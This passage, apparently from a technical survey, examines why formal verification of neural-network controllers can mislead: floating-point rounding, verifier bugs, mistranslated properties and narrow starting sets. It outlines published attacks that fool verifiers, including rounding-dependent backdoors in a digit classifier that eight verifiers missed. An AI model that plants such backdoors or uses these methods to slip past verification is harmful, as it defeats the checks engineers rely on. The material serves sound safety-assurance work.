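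### The network in the proof and the network in the machine

Most proofs are about real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round the result of most operations. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. In double precision, it is 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both precisions.

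Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to construct counterexamples to verified claims about image classifiers. They changed an image's brightness until the verifier MIPVerify could only just certify that no small change would alter its classification. They then took from the verifier the allowed variant closest to being misclassified, and added random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to that variant's pixels until the implementation being tested misclassified it. This worked against each of the five PyTorch implementations they tested. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also reports violations for unaltered test images.

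Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used rounding to build backdoors into a digit classifier. They added neurons that compute sums like the one above, whose results depend on the precision or the order of addition. A wrong result changes the classification. On a graphics card, one of these networks classified 98.11% of test digits correctly when it processed ten images at a time, and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. All eight verifiers they tested, including β-CROWN, missed the backdoor that depends on precision and another that depends on a rare order of addition, although that order never occurred in the eight environments they tried.

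These are attacks, and a controller trained in good faith is unlikely to contain weights of 2²⁴. Single-precision rounding changes the result of an operation by at most about 6 parts in 10⁸. For a network with a few hundred neurons and ordinary weights, the total rounding error is normally tiny compared with a margin like the 0.2 in the two-mode example. Rounding matters more for proofs with almost no margin, for networks from an untrusted supplier, and for controllers that pick the highest-scoring action. Near the border between two actions, any rounding error can change the choice, so the proof has to cover both actions.

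Converting and scaling a network can introduce larger differences than rounding does. To run immrax in their comparison, Akinwande and colleagues wrote a converter for the network files and checked that its outputs agreed with their own to within 10⁻⁴, which is over a thousand times the rounding error of a single operation. Papers can also differ in how they scale a network's output. For TORA's sigmoid controller, Sasaki and colleagues multiply the output by 11, while Akinwande and colleagues multiply it by 22 and subtract 11. If the output lies between 0 and 1, as a sigmoid's does, the first formula can never give a negative control input. The docking benchmark avoids this ambiguity by including the scaling in the network file as extra layers.

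According to Szász and colleagues, a sound check of the deployed network requires the machine to add in a fixed order and the verifier to follow that order with the same precision and rounding. Fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known bound, is an alternative. Either way, the engineers have to choose the arithmetic before the proof. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* notes that verifiers designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for quantised ones, whose weights have only a few bits.

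### Errors in the tool

According to Jia and Rinard, the verifiers Reluplex and MIPVerify have occasionally produced wrong results on large benchmarks. One source of such errors is the optimisation software inside a verifier. Szász and colleagues repeated a 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues that causes numerical errors in this software. The attack worked on MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, but not on β-CROWN, DeepPoly or DeepZ. MIPVerify and OvertPoly both rely on the commercial solver Gurobi, so the same weakness might affect closed-loop proofs, though nobody appears to have tried the attack on one.

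A crash does less harm than a false "verified" result because it can't be mistaken for a proof. CORA, for example, crashed partway through the discrete-time cruise-control benchmark when run with the settings from its own competition script, so Akinwande and colleagues had to use less precise settings.

Agreement between tools is some reassurance. In the 2026 competition, results from CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach never contradicted one another, though each tool left some instances unresolved. The tools represent sets differently and use largely separate code, so an error common to all three is unlikely. Results that only one tool obtained, such as CORA's partial cart-pole proof, lack this check, but simulation helps because a single simulated trajectory outside the computed sets would expose a mistake. The competition's common server makes the results repeatable, but a tool with a bug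 would still produce the same wrong answer each time.

The strongest protection is a separate program that checks the proof. It can be much simpler than the tool that found it:

- For a barrier function, the checker confirms the three defining conditions. It does not matter how the tool found the function.
- For branch and bound, it confirms that the parts cover the whole domain and recomputes the bound on each part.
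- For a flowpipe, it repeats the last Picard pass on each segment and confirms that the new remainder lies inside the old one.

The checker has to do this in exact arithmetic or with all rounding directed outwards, which takes time. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2012 that validating the numerical calculations was the hardest computational part of Flyspeck, a project to formally prove the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing. Of the methods in earlier sections, the control envelopes checked in KeYmaera X and the certificates checked in Lean come closest to this standard. But in the envelope method, KeYmaera X checks only the plant's half of the argument, and the network's half still depends on an ordinary verifier.

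### The property and the starting set

In the attitude-control benchmark, the property to verify is that a rotating body avoids one small six-dimensional box. A body that tumbles out of control satisfies this property as long as it misses the box, so "verified" does not mean that the controller stabilises the body. An easy way to test whether a result depends on the network is to replace the network with one that does nothing and run the tool again. If the property still holds, the original proof provides little information about the network. This was the case for nearly all the cells that CLIPPER settled in the emergency braking study.

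Properties also change when people translate them. In the competition, the quadrotor has to reach a band of altitudes and remain there. Akinwande and colleagues require only that it reach the band at some step, with no unsafe states, so a quadrotor that flew through the band would pass. No tool proved even this weaker version in discrete time.

The printed description of VerticalCAS contains two apparent mistakes. Sasaki and colleagues give the advisories' climb rates in feet per second, so "climb at least 1500" would require supersonic flight. They presumably mean feet per minute, which makes the threshold 25 feet per second. The unit affects the result because the pilot stops accelerating once the aircraft complies. Starting from a descent at 19.5 feet per second and using the middle acceleration, the aircraft would reach a threshold of 25 after five seconds, but would not reach 1,500 within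 the ten-second horizon. The printed equation also adds one each second to the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, when it should subtract one. The code that the tools ran may well be correct, but a verifier cannot detect this kind of error because the specification is its only definition of safety.

The starting set and the assumed human behaviour need the same scrutiny. CORA's cart-pole result covers less than 3% of the intended starting volume, and a "verified" VerticalCAS run covers only one rule for how the pilot behaves. Engineers can look for gaps by recording where the real system starts and how people use it, but these records, like any other test, can miss cases.

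### What a margin can absorb

An unsat answer from dReal covers only the exact formula, so it gives no margin for error unless the formula includes one. To include a margin of 0.2 in the two-mode example, we replace x1 = x0 + u0 in the lower mode with |x1 − x0 − u0| ≤ 0.2 and change the upper mode in the same way. If dReal then returns unsat for the query whether x1 can leave [−1, 1], the system is safe for every error of up to 0.2 per step.

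With this margin, the proof holds as long as all errors together shift the next state by no more than 0.2. These errors include a slightly wrong friction coefficient, the difference between an Euler step and the true motion, and rounding in the deployed network. The margin also makes small numerical errors in the tool less dangerous, but it does not protect against a mistake in the tool's logic.

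A δ-sat answer can serve as a warning about the same small errors, though an imprecise one, because δ also relaxes the neurons' equations.

Neither helps with a wrong unit, a starting set that is too small or a property that doesn't cover the danger. For the racing car, a margin of a few centimetres per ray would have covered ordinary measurement noise, but a reflection can make a ray's reading wrong by several metres.
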